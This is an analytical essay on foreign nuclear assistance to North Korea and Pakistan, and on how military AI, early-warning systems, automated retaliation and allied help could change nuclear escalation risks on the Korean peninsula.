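Kroenig found no support in his data for the common assumption that poor states sell nuclear technology for money, according to the abstract of a second 2009 article, *Exporting the Bomb*. In a 2010 summary of his book of the same name, he argues that suppliers consider power, which he defines as the ability to invade the recipient. A state that could invade has the most to lose from helping, because a nuclear-armed recipient is much harder to invade or threaten. A state is more likely to help if it is too weak to invade the recipient, shares an enemy with it, and doesn't depend on a superpower for protection.

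By these tests, Russia and China have mixed motives in North Korea. Both see the United States as an enemy, as North Korea does, and neither relies on it for protection. But both also border North Korea, and before it had nuclear weapons they could have sent an army across. In 2010 Kroenig argued that Russia and China tolerated Iran's nuclear programme because a bomb in a distant region doesn't threaten a middle power. North Korea is close to both, which may be why they voted for sanctions on it for so long. Now that it has an arsenal, they have mostly lost the option of invading, so a supplier gives up less by helping further.

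Money may matter more than Kroenig allows. In the summer of 1984, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, China was secretly shipping sensitive nuclear material to India, which was both China's rival and Pakistan's enemy. A wish to constrain India can't explain those shipments. The material was probably heavy water, which some reactors need and which Kroenig doesn't count as sensitive help. Russia's present trade with North Korea also looks like a sale, with North Korea providing shells and soldiers in return.

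### Civilian help

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied the peaceful help that Kroenig left out, compiling more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

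Fuhrmann extended this work in his book *Atomic Assistance*. Its main result, as he summarises it in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the risk of proliferation grows as a state accumulates help, particularly if an international crisis follows. He had already argued in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that help trains people and creates a nuclear bureaucracy, so when a crisis makes leaders want a bomb, the state already has experts who can tell them how to start.

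The dissertation also finds that states already seeking weapons were more likely to receive civilian help. Some of the link between help and weapons therefore comes from ambitions those states had before they received it.

Kroenig also tested reactor help and, contrary to Fuhrmann, found that states that had received it from abroad were, if anything, less likely to build a bomb. He suggests that some states accepted reactors in return for giving up weapons, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. The two studies used somewhat different measures. Kroenig asked only whether a state had ever received a reactor, while Fuhrmann looked at how much help had built up.

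Nicholas Miller goes further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and makes sanctions hurt more, since a state with power stations depends on foreign suppliers. He counts all states that tried to build a bomb, whether or not they succeeded. His argument fits the many countries that run reactors and have never sought a weapon, but Fuhrmann's better describes what happened in North Korea.

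### The Soviet reactor at Yongbyon

According to RUSI, the Soviet Union helped North Korea build a research reactor, the IRT-2000, at Yongbyon from 1961 to 1965 and supplied fuel rods until 1973. Soviet institutes also trained North Korean scientists. The reactor was too small to make much plutonium. In the 1980s North Korean engineers built a larger one beside it, based on a British design that had long been public. The larger reactor has produced the country's weapons plutonium.

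The Soviet Union gave North Korea no sensitive help by Kroenig's definition, but it provided the nuclear programme's site and first trained staff. It also tried to keep the programme civilian. In 1985 it persuaded North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising power reactors, which it never delivered.

Moscow's control weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea tried to recruit former Soviet nuclear scientists, with what RUSI calls moderate success. In 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to Pyongyang. In 2016 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian businessman who had sold goods since 2011 to a North Korean company supporting the nuclear weapons programme. So some of the most useful Russian help came from individuals the state had failed to stop or had not tried to stop.

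### The Chinese design in Pakistan

China's help to Pakistan was a state policy. According to Kroenig, it ran from 1981 to 1986 and included enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig reports the view that Pakistan would have struggled to make an implosion weapon without the Chinese design. Such a weapon uses explosives to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear explosion. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990 and tested one in 1998. It had a large programme of its own by then, and its best-known scientist, A. Q. Khan, had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s, so Chinese help probably saved years without determining whether Pakistan got the bomb.

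China couldn't control what Pakistan later shared. Between 1987 and 2002, Khan and his network passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig treats these transfers as state policy because army chiefs and heads of state supported them, but Pakistan's government has blamed Khan. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found a bomb design with notes in Chinese.

Libya had a bomb design and centrifuge parts from the A. Q. Khan network, and plenty of oil money, but never came close to building a weapon. Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that states which buy nuclear technology still struggle without the practical knowledge that comes from years of running a programme. Centrifuges spin at roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. North Korea received centrifuge technology from the same network and did succeed, after decades of training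 nuclear engineers.

### Locks on the weapons

Great powers can also offer help meant to make weapons safer. The best-known device for this is the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon that interrupts its arming circuits until someone enters a code. Senior commanders hold the codes and release them only with a launch order. Modern versions disable the weapon after a few wrong entries, and designers place them so deep inside that a thief would have to wreck the weapon to bypass them.

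President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied crews had American bombs on their aircraft. The locks stop a thief or a disobedient officer, but not a leader who holds the codes. They also don't prevent an accidental explosion in a fire or a plane crash, so engineers use other features for that, such as explosives that are hard to set off.

Those who favour sharing the locks argue that a nuclear explosion is a disaster whoever owns the weapon. The Kennedy administration described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it. Giving another state the hardware is harder. An engineer can't fit a lock deep inside a weapon without knowing how the weapon works, so both sides have to reveal secrets. The supplier may also be suspected of hiding a switch that would disable the recipient's arsenal. A leader who trusts the locks may move weapons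 from central storage to units in the field, where they could be used sooner.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that extremists might seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard them. The United States paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, trained Pakistani staff and helped to build a training centre. American officials argued over whether to share permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and decided against it, mainly on legal grounds. Pakistanis also worried that such technology might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

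Pakistan didn't let the Americans see how it used much of the equipment, so Washington couldn't tell what its money had achieved. Pakistani officials say their own engineers have since built code locks. No theft of a Pakistani weapon is publicly known from before 2001, so the lack of known thefts since then is weak evidence that the aid worked. Still, the programme shows that a government suspicious of its helper may accept guard equipment and training.

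### When it makes sense to assist

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, start from the premise that export controls on nuclear materials and technology make a state that builds the bomb anyway more likely to end up with unsafe weapons. They model the United States choosing whether to uphold the controls and hope the state gives up its weapons, attack the state's nuclear sites, or accept the new nuclear power and help make its arsenal safe.

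The best choice depends partly on American priorities. A purist government cares most about limiting the number of nuclear states, while a pragmatist one will accept a new one if its weapons are safe. The choice also depends on the other state's size, friendliness and willingness to take risks, and on how far its programme has advanced. Feaver and Niou divide that process into four stages: before the state has a weapon, when it has one but hasn't deployed it, during deployment, and after full deployment.

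The case for helping a state secure its nuclear weapons is strongest when the state is friendly and has already deployed them. Before deployment, pressure or an attack may still prevent the danger, but afterwards an attack risks nuclear retaliation and condemnation doesn't make the weapons any safer. A friendly state's weapons also aren't aimed at the country helping to secure them.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case and model it as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and tries to learn from what the other does. North Korea wants both purist and pragmatist types of the United States never to attack, while the United States wants North Korea never to deploy, whether or not it is the type that would take the risk. If the United States offered safety help early, Pyongyang would conclude that Washington was willing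 to live with its weapons and would have less reason to stop.

Critics of assistance make a broader version of the same point. If states that break the rules get help, others will expect it too. Leaving aside the signalling, the trade-off comes down to this:

help is worth giving if (p − q) × H > R + D

Here p is the yearly chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion without help, q is the chance with help, and H is the harm such an explosion would do. R is the harm done by rewarding a rule-breaker, and D is the added danger from weapons that their owner now feels free to deploy. Suppose locks on the weapons cut the yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the locks also encouraged the owner to disperse its weapons, and this raised the yearly chance of a deliberate strike by more than 1 in 2,000, the help would do more harm than good even if no other state noticed. Nobody can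 measure these chances for North Korea, so help is much easier to defend if it lowers the chance of an accidental or unauthorised explosion without raising D.

### Should Russia or China help secure North Korea's weapons?

Feaver and Niou wrote about American choices, but their questions also apply to Russia and China. Both countries were officially purists when they voted for UN sanctions on North Korea. Now that their joint statements no longer call for it to disarm, they behave more like pragmatists.

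North Korea is friendly to Russia and dependent on China, though neither trusts it much. It has already deployed nuclear-capable missiles, so it is too late to prevent deployment, and neither neighbour shows any interest in attacking. That leaves condemnation, which has not made the warheads safer, or assistance. China and Russia would also suffer from an accident. Yongbyon is only about 100 kilometres from the Chinese border, and an unauthorised launch at South Korea could start a war bordering both countries.

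The framework therefore favours assistance, but not the kinds that would make North Korea's weapons much easier to use. Secure communications or early-warning data would help Kim Jong Un order a launch as well as prevent one. Code locks would reduce the risk from a disobedient officer, but they would also make it safer for Kim to send warheads to front-line units or, eventually, to submarines. How much control over launches he would then delegate depends on North Korea's own launch rules. Advice on guarding storage sites, screening staff and keeping warheads apart from missiles would do much less to make the weapons easier to use, and keeping them apart prevents many accidents without any electronics.

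North Korea would also have to accept the help. Pakistanis worried that American locks for their nuclear weapons might contain a hidden switch to disable them, even though the United States was giving Pakistan billions in aid. Kim has more reason to be suspicious, because a Chinese or Russian engineer who knew his locks would know how to keep him from using his weapons. He would probably accept written advice but refuse inspectors, so the helper would never learn whether the advice had worked.

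The law also limits what help Russia and China can give. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons, and UN resolutions forbid technical help with North Korea's weapons. Putting a lock inside a warhead would be very hard to reconcile with either rule, but sharing published safety manuals or agreeing to report accidents would be much easier to defend.

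The reward objection is strongest in South Korea, where many people already want their country to have its own bomb. If Russian engineers openly worked on North Korean warheads, those people would gain a strong argument. So the best policy for either Russia or China is probably to offer general safety advice and an emergency line for reporting accidents, and to stay away from the weapons themselves. China is the better candidate because it has never needed North Korean shells and has less reason to secretly provide other help.

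### What carries over to AI

In Kroenig's study, states gained most from nuclear help when it took them past the hardest step, making fissile material. Getting a good model is no longer the hardest step in AI, because North Korea can download one. A great power could add more by sending chips, combat footage, or engineers who have made AI systems work in war. The Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant ran are therefore a closer precedent than the bomb design China supplied. A Russian engineer who spent six months helping a North Korean drone team work out why its software mistakes tractors for tanks would pass on practical knowledge that a downloaded model lacks.

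AI also has many civilian uses, like the research reactors Fuhrmann studied. Chinese universities that work on image recognition with North Koreans are training scientists, as Soviet institutes did. But Miller's reassuring findings about nuclear energy are a poor guide to AI, because the restraints in his argument are mostly missing. A supplier can stop sending fuel for a reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors. University computer rooms have no such inspections, and a supplier cannot take back a model that has been copied.

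Suppliers also have less reason to withhold AI than nuclear technology. Kroenig argues that strong states refuse to share the bomb because it would stop them from invading the recipient. A drone that finds its own target would make an invasion more costly without ruling it out, so Russia gives up less by sharing that than by sharing warhead technology. AI could also spread from one recipient to the next, as nuclear technology did from China to Pakistan to Libya, but much faster, because copying a file takes minutes. This hardly matters for general models that are already public, but it would matter if Russia gave North Korea a model trained on Russia's own pictures of Patriot batteries, because North Korea sells weapons abroad and could sell the model too.

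During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear exports, both their own and their allies'. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that this cooperation sustained the whole non-proliferation system and that rivalry is now eroding it. The United States, Russia and China have no comparable agreement on military AI, so they would have to develop similar limits on suppliers from scratch.

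The comparison fails most clearly on detection. Kroenig thinks his list of recipients is close to complete because secret nuclear transfers usually come to light within a few years. Enrichment plants are large and need many workers, and a nuclear test shakes the ground, so he could date most states' first weapon to the year. A hard drive of combat footage leaves no such trace, and no single event marks the day a state acquires military AI. The lack of public evidence that Russia has given North Korea such footage is therefore much less reassuring than a similar lack of evidence about enriched uranium would be.

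## How theory says AI and outside help change nuclear escalation

Any state with nuclear weapons wants them always to fire on a proper order and never without one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that no organisation can fully meet both demands. Code locks, two-person rules and separate storage of warheads and missiles make an unwanted launch less likely, but each can also prevent a launch that was properly ordered.

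North Korea has an acute form of this problem because only Kim Jong Un can order a nuclear launch and South Korea openly plans for attacks on him. Under a plan called Kill Chain, South Korea would destroy North Korean missile launchers before they fired. Under another, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would strike the North's leaders and main military sites. In December 2017 it also set up a brigade of 1,000 commandos to kill the leadership, according to Asia Times. If nobody else can order a launch, an attack that kills Kim before he can order retaliation, which strategists call a decapitation strike, could make his whole arsenal useless. But anyone he gave launch authority could launch without him or use that authority to replace him.

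### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. It gives Kim sole command, assisted by a "state nuclear forces command organization" whose members he appoints. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

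This provision applies if the command system is in danger, even if Kim is still alive, and the quoted text doesn't specify who judges the danger. The law also sets out five conditions for using nuclear weapons, which include attacks that North Korea only believes are coming. The 2013 law it replaced referred to deterring an attack by a nuclear-armed state and retaliating for one. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, the new law appears to signal that North Korea would use tactical nuclear weapons first to stop an operation against its leaders.

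North Korea's parliament also amended the constitution in March 2026. South Korea's unification ministry disclosed the changes on 6 May, and North Korea put the new text online on 11 November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). The published text fits the copy Seoul had obtained, so South Korea's information on this point was good.

Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. In one passage the institute writes that Kim "should" delegate, but the translation it prints has "may", as does Kwon's *North Korea adds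 territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (2026). "May" leaves the choice to Kim and doesn't show that he has delegated anything.

Some press reports have merged the constitution with the 2022 law. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, describes an automatic strike if Kim dies, but the word "automatically" comes from the law. Bulin also links the amendment to the American seizure of Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader on 28 February, less than four weeks before the parliament voted. These events may well have hastened the clause, but Kim was already worried about decapitation in 2022.

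### Who would give the order

*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022) describes five models for how Kim could keep his nuclear weapons usable after his death. The 18-month study drew on interviews with more than 20 specialists and a comparison of other nuclear states, so its findings are informed judgement rather than a report of what outsiders have observed.

| Model | What happens if Kim can't command | Main danger for Kim |
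|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared in advance | The order may never reach them, and nobody can adapt it |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders choose how to strike, but only if he has already ordered nuclear use | He may give the order too late, or too early out of fear |
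| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under conditions he set beforehand | Officers with poor information may launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Commanders control short-range weapons, and long-range ones stay under his personal order | A mistake at the front starts a nuclear war |

A follow-up, 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, judged the 2022 law closest to the automatic model. It expected a prepared order to fire the available weapons at chosen targets, with no review by surviving leaders. Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear strategy, thought the wording might instead mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The 2026 clause fits Panda's reading better because it names a body that could make that decision.

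The clause doesn't mention field commanders, but Khang Vu writes in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) that North Korea has already given them launch authority in advance. Neither text establishes that, although North Korea could delegate this authority in a war. Narang and Panda argued in *Command and Control in North Korea* (2017) that Kim probably keeps tight control in peacetime, perhaps by storing weapons unassembled, but that this would change once he sent assembled weapons into the field. American jamming might then cut off the crews, and a commander who feared that Kim was dead would have the physical means to launch. Narang and Panda call such a system "fail-deadly", as opposed to "fail-safe", meaning that its weapons are more likely to fire when something goes wrong.

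Narang and Panda had Pakistan in mind, where the army dominates politics and has little to fear from giving its own officers more power. *The Rorschach Test of New Nuclear Powers* (Long, 2017) instead compared North Korea with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders refused to give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, even during the Cuban missile crisis, because they feared losing control more than they feared a surprise attack. They refused even though, by one American official's later account, the United States could in 1961 have destroyed most of their ability to retaliate.

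The disagreement comes down to whether Kim fears his own generals more than he fears American missiles. Smith and Bernstein note that he has replaced senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did, which supports Long. The 2026 clause also fits Long's view, because it allows Kim to pass authority to people he has picked. Kim most likely keeps launch authority to himself in peacetime and would hand it to a few trusted people late in a crisis. The submarine now nearing completion will make this arrangement harder to maintain, since its crew would carry assembled weapons and might lose contact with Pyongyang for long periods.

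### Faster warning

A leader who might lose his weapons within minutes wants early notice of an attack. AI can combine radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages faster than human analysts, so it could give him a few more minutes to decide. But he might act on a false alarm. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state under pressure may adopt "launch on warning" (firing before the incoming missiles land). North Korea's own early warning is weak, and a missile from South Korea would reach Pyongyang in a few minutes.

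Horowitz and colleagues give reason to distrust a machine's warning of nuclear attack, because nobody has recorded the preparations for a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed state and a model therefore has no real examples to train on. At best it can detect unusual activity, and a country preparing to attack may look the same as one preparing to retaliate.

Even a very accurate system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The figures below are invented to show this. Suppose a system checks for an attack many times, and on each occasion the chance that one is under way is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 of the occasions when there is no attack. In 100,000 checks there would be 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99. The other 99,900 checks would produce 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm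 is real is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent

| Chance of an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 92% |

Cutting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 raises the figure to about 50 per cent, so an alarm is still as likely to be false as real. The next row shows a setting that a frightened government might choose. The system misses almost nothing but gives more false alarms, and 99 in 100 of its alarms are wrong.

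The last row has the same machine as the first, but a crisis has made an attack much more likely even before the alarm sounds, so a leader would have good reason to believe it. That holds only if the machine works as well in a crisis as in peacetime. Jamming, extra flights and troop movements could easily raise the false alarm rate to 1 in 10, and an alarm would then be real only about half the time.

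People don't always do this calculation. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at about half and correctly reported a malfunction. Other operators have trusted their machines too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews with Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft that their automated system had misidentified, although the crews had the final decision to fire.

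Leaders' beliefs can also bias a computer's assessments. In the early 1980s the Soviet KGB ran a computer program, VRYAN, which was supposed to show the leadership when the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched what their superiors already believed, and the program's results then reinforced their superiors' fear of the United States. A North Korean officer has at least as much reason to avoid contradicting his leader.

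Automation can also make warning systems more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software can filter out false signals and give leaders more time to think. Some of the improvement comes from showing operators what the sensors detected. Petrov's screen showed a missile strike warning when the satellite had detected only a flash. A screen that showed a flash would have left more of the judgement to him.

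How a state sets up such a warning system depends on how safe it feels. A government that is sure it can retaliate loses little by waiting, so it can set the system to give few false alarms. Chinese officials doubt that they would notice a surprise strike, so they worry more about missing a real attack. North Korea probably has even more reason to worry.

Outside help could make alarms much more reliable. If Kim had a second, independent warning system with the same accuracy and acted only when both raised the alarm, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 to 91 per cent, though he would miss 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1. Russia has its own early-warning radars, and Putin said in 2019 that it was helping China to build a warning system, but nobody has shown that Russia gives North Korea warning data. It has reportedly supplied mostly air defence and jamming equipment.

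Kim would also have to trust Russia's warnings. They could be wrong, late or deliberately false, and Russia might withhold one to stop him from acting. The benefit also depends on the Russian and North Korean systems making different mistakes. If North Korean radar operators heard the Russian alarm first, many of them would interpret their own data as confirming it.

### Retaliation without an order

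Kim could avoid trusting either a successor or his generals by having a machine retaliate for him. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Accounts of it differ, but Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct its main steps from interviews with former officers. Commanders would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground movement would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker, who could launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

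Perimeter needed no modern AI, and people still made the final decision. Long sees it as a technical way to avoid delegating authority to commanders in advance. Lee Sang-kyu, whose estimate of North Korea's arsenal is the highest published, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the 2022 provision for an automatic strike is probably closer to Perimeter than to delegation. He expects the North to try to build such a system in the long term.

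A "dead hand" would have advantages for Kim, because a machine can't hesitate, defect or take over the country. Asia Times reported that Michiru Nishida, a Japanese foreign ministry official, told a forum in Seoul before the 2022 law that North Korea ultimately wanted one, but it noted that there was no evidence Kim was building it. Horowitz and colleagues expect that a regime afraid of its own military elite might also prefer weapons without crews, since a small group of trusted people could control them. In 2023 North Korea announced tests of an underwater drone that it said could carry a nuclear warhead.

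The main danger, which Vu describes, is that AI-enabled weapons that retaliate when they lose touch with the leadership could mistake a temporary break in communications for a decapitation strike. The risk is greater for North Korea than it was for the Soviet Union, whose Perimeter system required signs of a nuclear explosion, which are hard to confuse with anything else. The strike Kim fears would probably use conventional missiles, which would not set off Perimeter's sensors. A North Korean version would therefore have to rely on weaker clues, such as silence from Pyongyang, which American jamming or a power cut would also cause in a war.

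The argument for automating retaliation is that a leader who is sure of striking back can wait. Former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to reassure their own leaders, who could then ride out an ambiguous warning without fearing that they had lost their chance to respond. Such a system could reassure Kim too, if he trusted it. It would do less to deter his enemies, because they can't see software. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't show the other driver.

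A human delegate would face the same silence and could make the same mistake. But a person can try another radio, look out of the window or refuse, roughly as Petrov did. Kim might see the chance of refusal as a defect, but for everyone else it is the strongest argument for keeping people in the process.

Outside help matters mostly by improving communications. More robust links to the launch units would make a false signal that Kim is dead less likely, whether a machine or an officer was monitoring them. They would also let Kim direct a longer nuclear war. Russia could share what it learned from building Perimeter, but there is no public evidence that it has, and Kim would probably distrust Russian engineers with this work as much as he would with code locks.

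### Finding the launchers

North Korea's missiles survive mainly by moving. To destroy a mobile launcher, an enemy has to find it, track it and hit it before it moves again or fires. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could help an enemy do this, because it can search far more satellite images and radar returns than people can. If Kim Jong Un comes to believe that his launchers will be found, he has a reason to use them while he still can. Kim Sang-bae applies this to South Korea and warns that AI meant to deter the North could lead the North to strike first if the AI threatened the survival of its nuclear force.

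Finding most of the launchers isn't enough for the attacker. In an invented example with 100 launchers, each has the same independent chance of being destroyed. If that chance is 90 per cent, ten survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is practically zero. At 99 per cent, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Real errors wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it every time.

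Kim's decision also depends on how sure he is that an attack is coming. Call that chance *q*. Let *W* be what he loses if he waits and the attack comes, and *F* what he loses by firing first. If waiting costs him nothing when no attack comes, he does better to fire first only when:

*q* × *W* > *F*

Firing first would be a disaster for North Korea's leader, since the United States warned in its 2022 nuclear strategy that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime. With invented values of 90 for *F*, his loss from firing first, and 100 for *W*, his loss from waiting when an attack is coming, he should hold fire unless he is more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. If the enemy is good at finding launchers, he would also lose his weapons by waiting. If that raised *W* to 225, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

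Better warning and better hunting can therefore combine to make mistaken nuclear attacks more likely. If Kim's threshold were 40 per cent, he would ignore an alarm that was real 9 per cent of the time but act on one that was real 50 per cent of the time, and half of those nuclear attacks would be mistakes. More reliable warning is safer only if the people using it also feel safe enough to wait.

The Soviet Union was badly exposed in 1961 and didn't fire first, which is some reason to doubt that vulnerability alone leads to war. Horowitz and colleagues also stress that a disarming strike needs accurate positions for all the launchers at once, which is much harder than finding them one by one. North Korea has more missiles, and more kinds of them, than it did in 2017, when Long thought that the United States could probably still disarm it. But this is reassuring only if Kim believes that some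 of his missiles would survive a strike, and he can't inspect American software to check.

Vu raises the possibility that AI would also give North Korea's enemies new targets. If North Korea's weapons depended on data centres, an attack on those or on the electricity supply could look like the start of an attempt to disarm it. This would be a problem only if Kim connected weapons to central computers, which a launcher running a small model on board doesn't need.

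Air defence is the outside help that most directly affects whether launchers survive. If defences stopped one attack in ten in the 99 per cent example, about 11 launchers would survive instead of one. Modest help could therefore restore Kim's confidence that he can retaliate, which would give him less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. However, the equipment Russia has reportedly sent is short-range, so it can guard a headquarters or a ship but not launchers scattered over the mountains.

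Security can also make a leader bolder. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that a nuclear force better able to survive an attack could encourage North Korea to provoke its neighbours more. Pakistan is the usual precedent. In 1999, a year after its first nuclear tests, it sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir, apparently counting on its weapons to limit India's response. A more secure force can give a leader less reason to start a nuclear war in a panic while also leading to more small clashes that might cause one. Help that protects the force without improving the North's ability to attack, such as hardened shelters, would have the best chance of reducing the risk of panic without encouraging provocation.

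AI might also help states build nuclear weapons undetected. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models could replace some of the scarce expertise needed to design weapons and enrichment plants, while inspectors improve their methods only occasionally, usually after a scandal. In their model, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is about 16 per cent if AI progress levels off and 33 per cent if its relevant abilities double every seven months. It reaches 76 per cent if states also try more often because they expect to go undetected. Allison and Herzog chose many of the inputs for plausibility and present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. North Korea already has the bomb, so there the argument applies mostly to hidden enrichment plants and extra warheads. These would worsen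 an arms race but make a disarming strike less tempting, since no attacker could be sure of having counted everything.

### Conventional weapons near nuclear ones

AI is also spreading through conventional weapons, and on the Korean peninsula many of these are hard to tell from nuclear ones. Kim Sang-bae writes that in October 2026 North Korea demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) describes exercises in which the North practises tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command posts. The North could also hit these targets with missiles of the same types carrying conventional warheads.

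AI could worsen this existing confusion by putting more weapons in the air and leaving less time to judge each one. A missile that chooses its target in the last seconds may also hit something planners never meant to attack. If it steered towards an American early-warning radar instead of a lorry, Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was next.

According to SIPRI, AI-guided conventional weapons could threaten the systems that control nuclear forces, and states without nuclear weapons could own them too. Using such weapons could cause inadvertent escalation. For example, South Korean drones might destroy a communications bunker to stop artillery fire on Seoul. If the bunker also served North Korea's nuclear forces, the attack would meet the condition for an automatic strike in North Korea's 2022 law, whether or not Seoul knew what the bunker was for.

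The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* cites India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan as an attack on nuclear-related sites. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had no published rule for automatic retaliation.

Better conventional weapons might also reduce the role of nuclear ones. A missile that lands a kilometre off needs a nuclear warhead to close an air base, whereas an accurate one can damage the runway with ordinary explosives. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state which falls behind in conventional automation may rely more on its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, Russian help with drones could narrow the conventional gap with South Korea and give Kim more options short of nuclear use. Those options would make nuclear use less likely in the first days of a war, but they would also give him more ways to start one.

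### Restraint and entanglement

An ally changes both sides' expectations as well as their weapons. Han argues that the 2024 treaty with Russia works as a military alliance and emboldens Pyongyang. The argument is plausible, but border incidents don't prove it, because similar ones happened before the treaty. In September 2026 a mine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone, and South Korea concluded that the mine was North Korean. A similar explosion maimed two soldiers in 2015.

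The Korean War shows how a small ally can draw a large one into a conflict. Kim Il Sung, the present leader's grandfather, got Stalin's approval to invade the South in 1950, and within months China was fighting the United States to save Kim's government. A large ally can also restrain a small one. When North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, American officials thought South Korea's first plans for retaliation were excessive and pressed it to respond more cautiously, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary.

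Russia's ability to restrain Kim depends on his needing something it can withhold, such as ammunition or spare parts for air defence systems, which he would run short of in a war. A trained AI model doesn't give Russia this influence, because Kim could keep using it after a quarrel. Having its own people in North Korea would also make Russia's decision harder. American planners might hesitate to bomb a base with Russian instructors on it, which would protect Kim, but if they did bomb it, Moscow would have to decide how to respond to the deaths of Russians. China, with its economic influence over the North, is more likely than Russia to press Kim to stop.

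### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel are not on the list.

Nuclear-armed states differ in what they say about human control. The United States, which renewed its commitment in May 2026, promises to keep a human "in the loop" both in informing the president's decisions and in carrying them out. India promises only that decisions on nuclear weapons will stay under human control, which would allow the prime minister to act on a warning produced by a machine. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia says that human judgement plays the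 decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it. SIPRI (2026) notes that scholars still disagree about what the phrase means.

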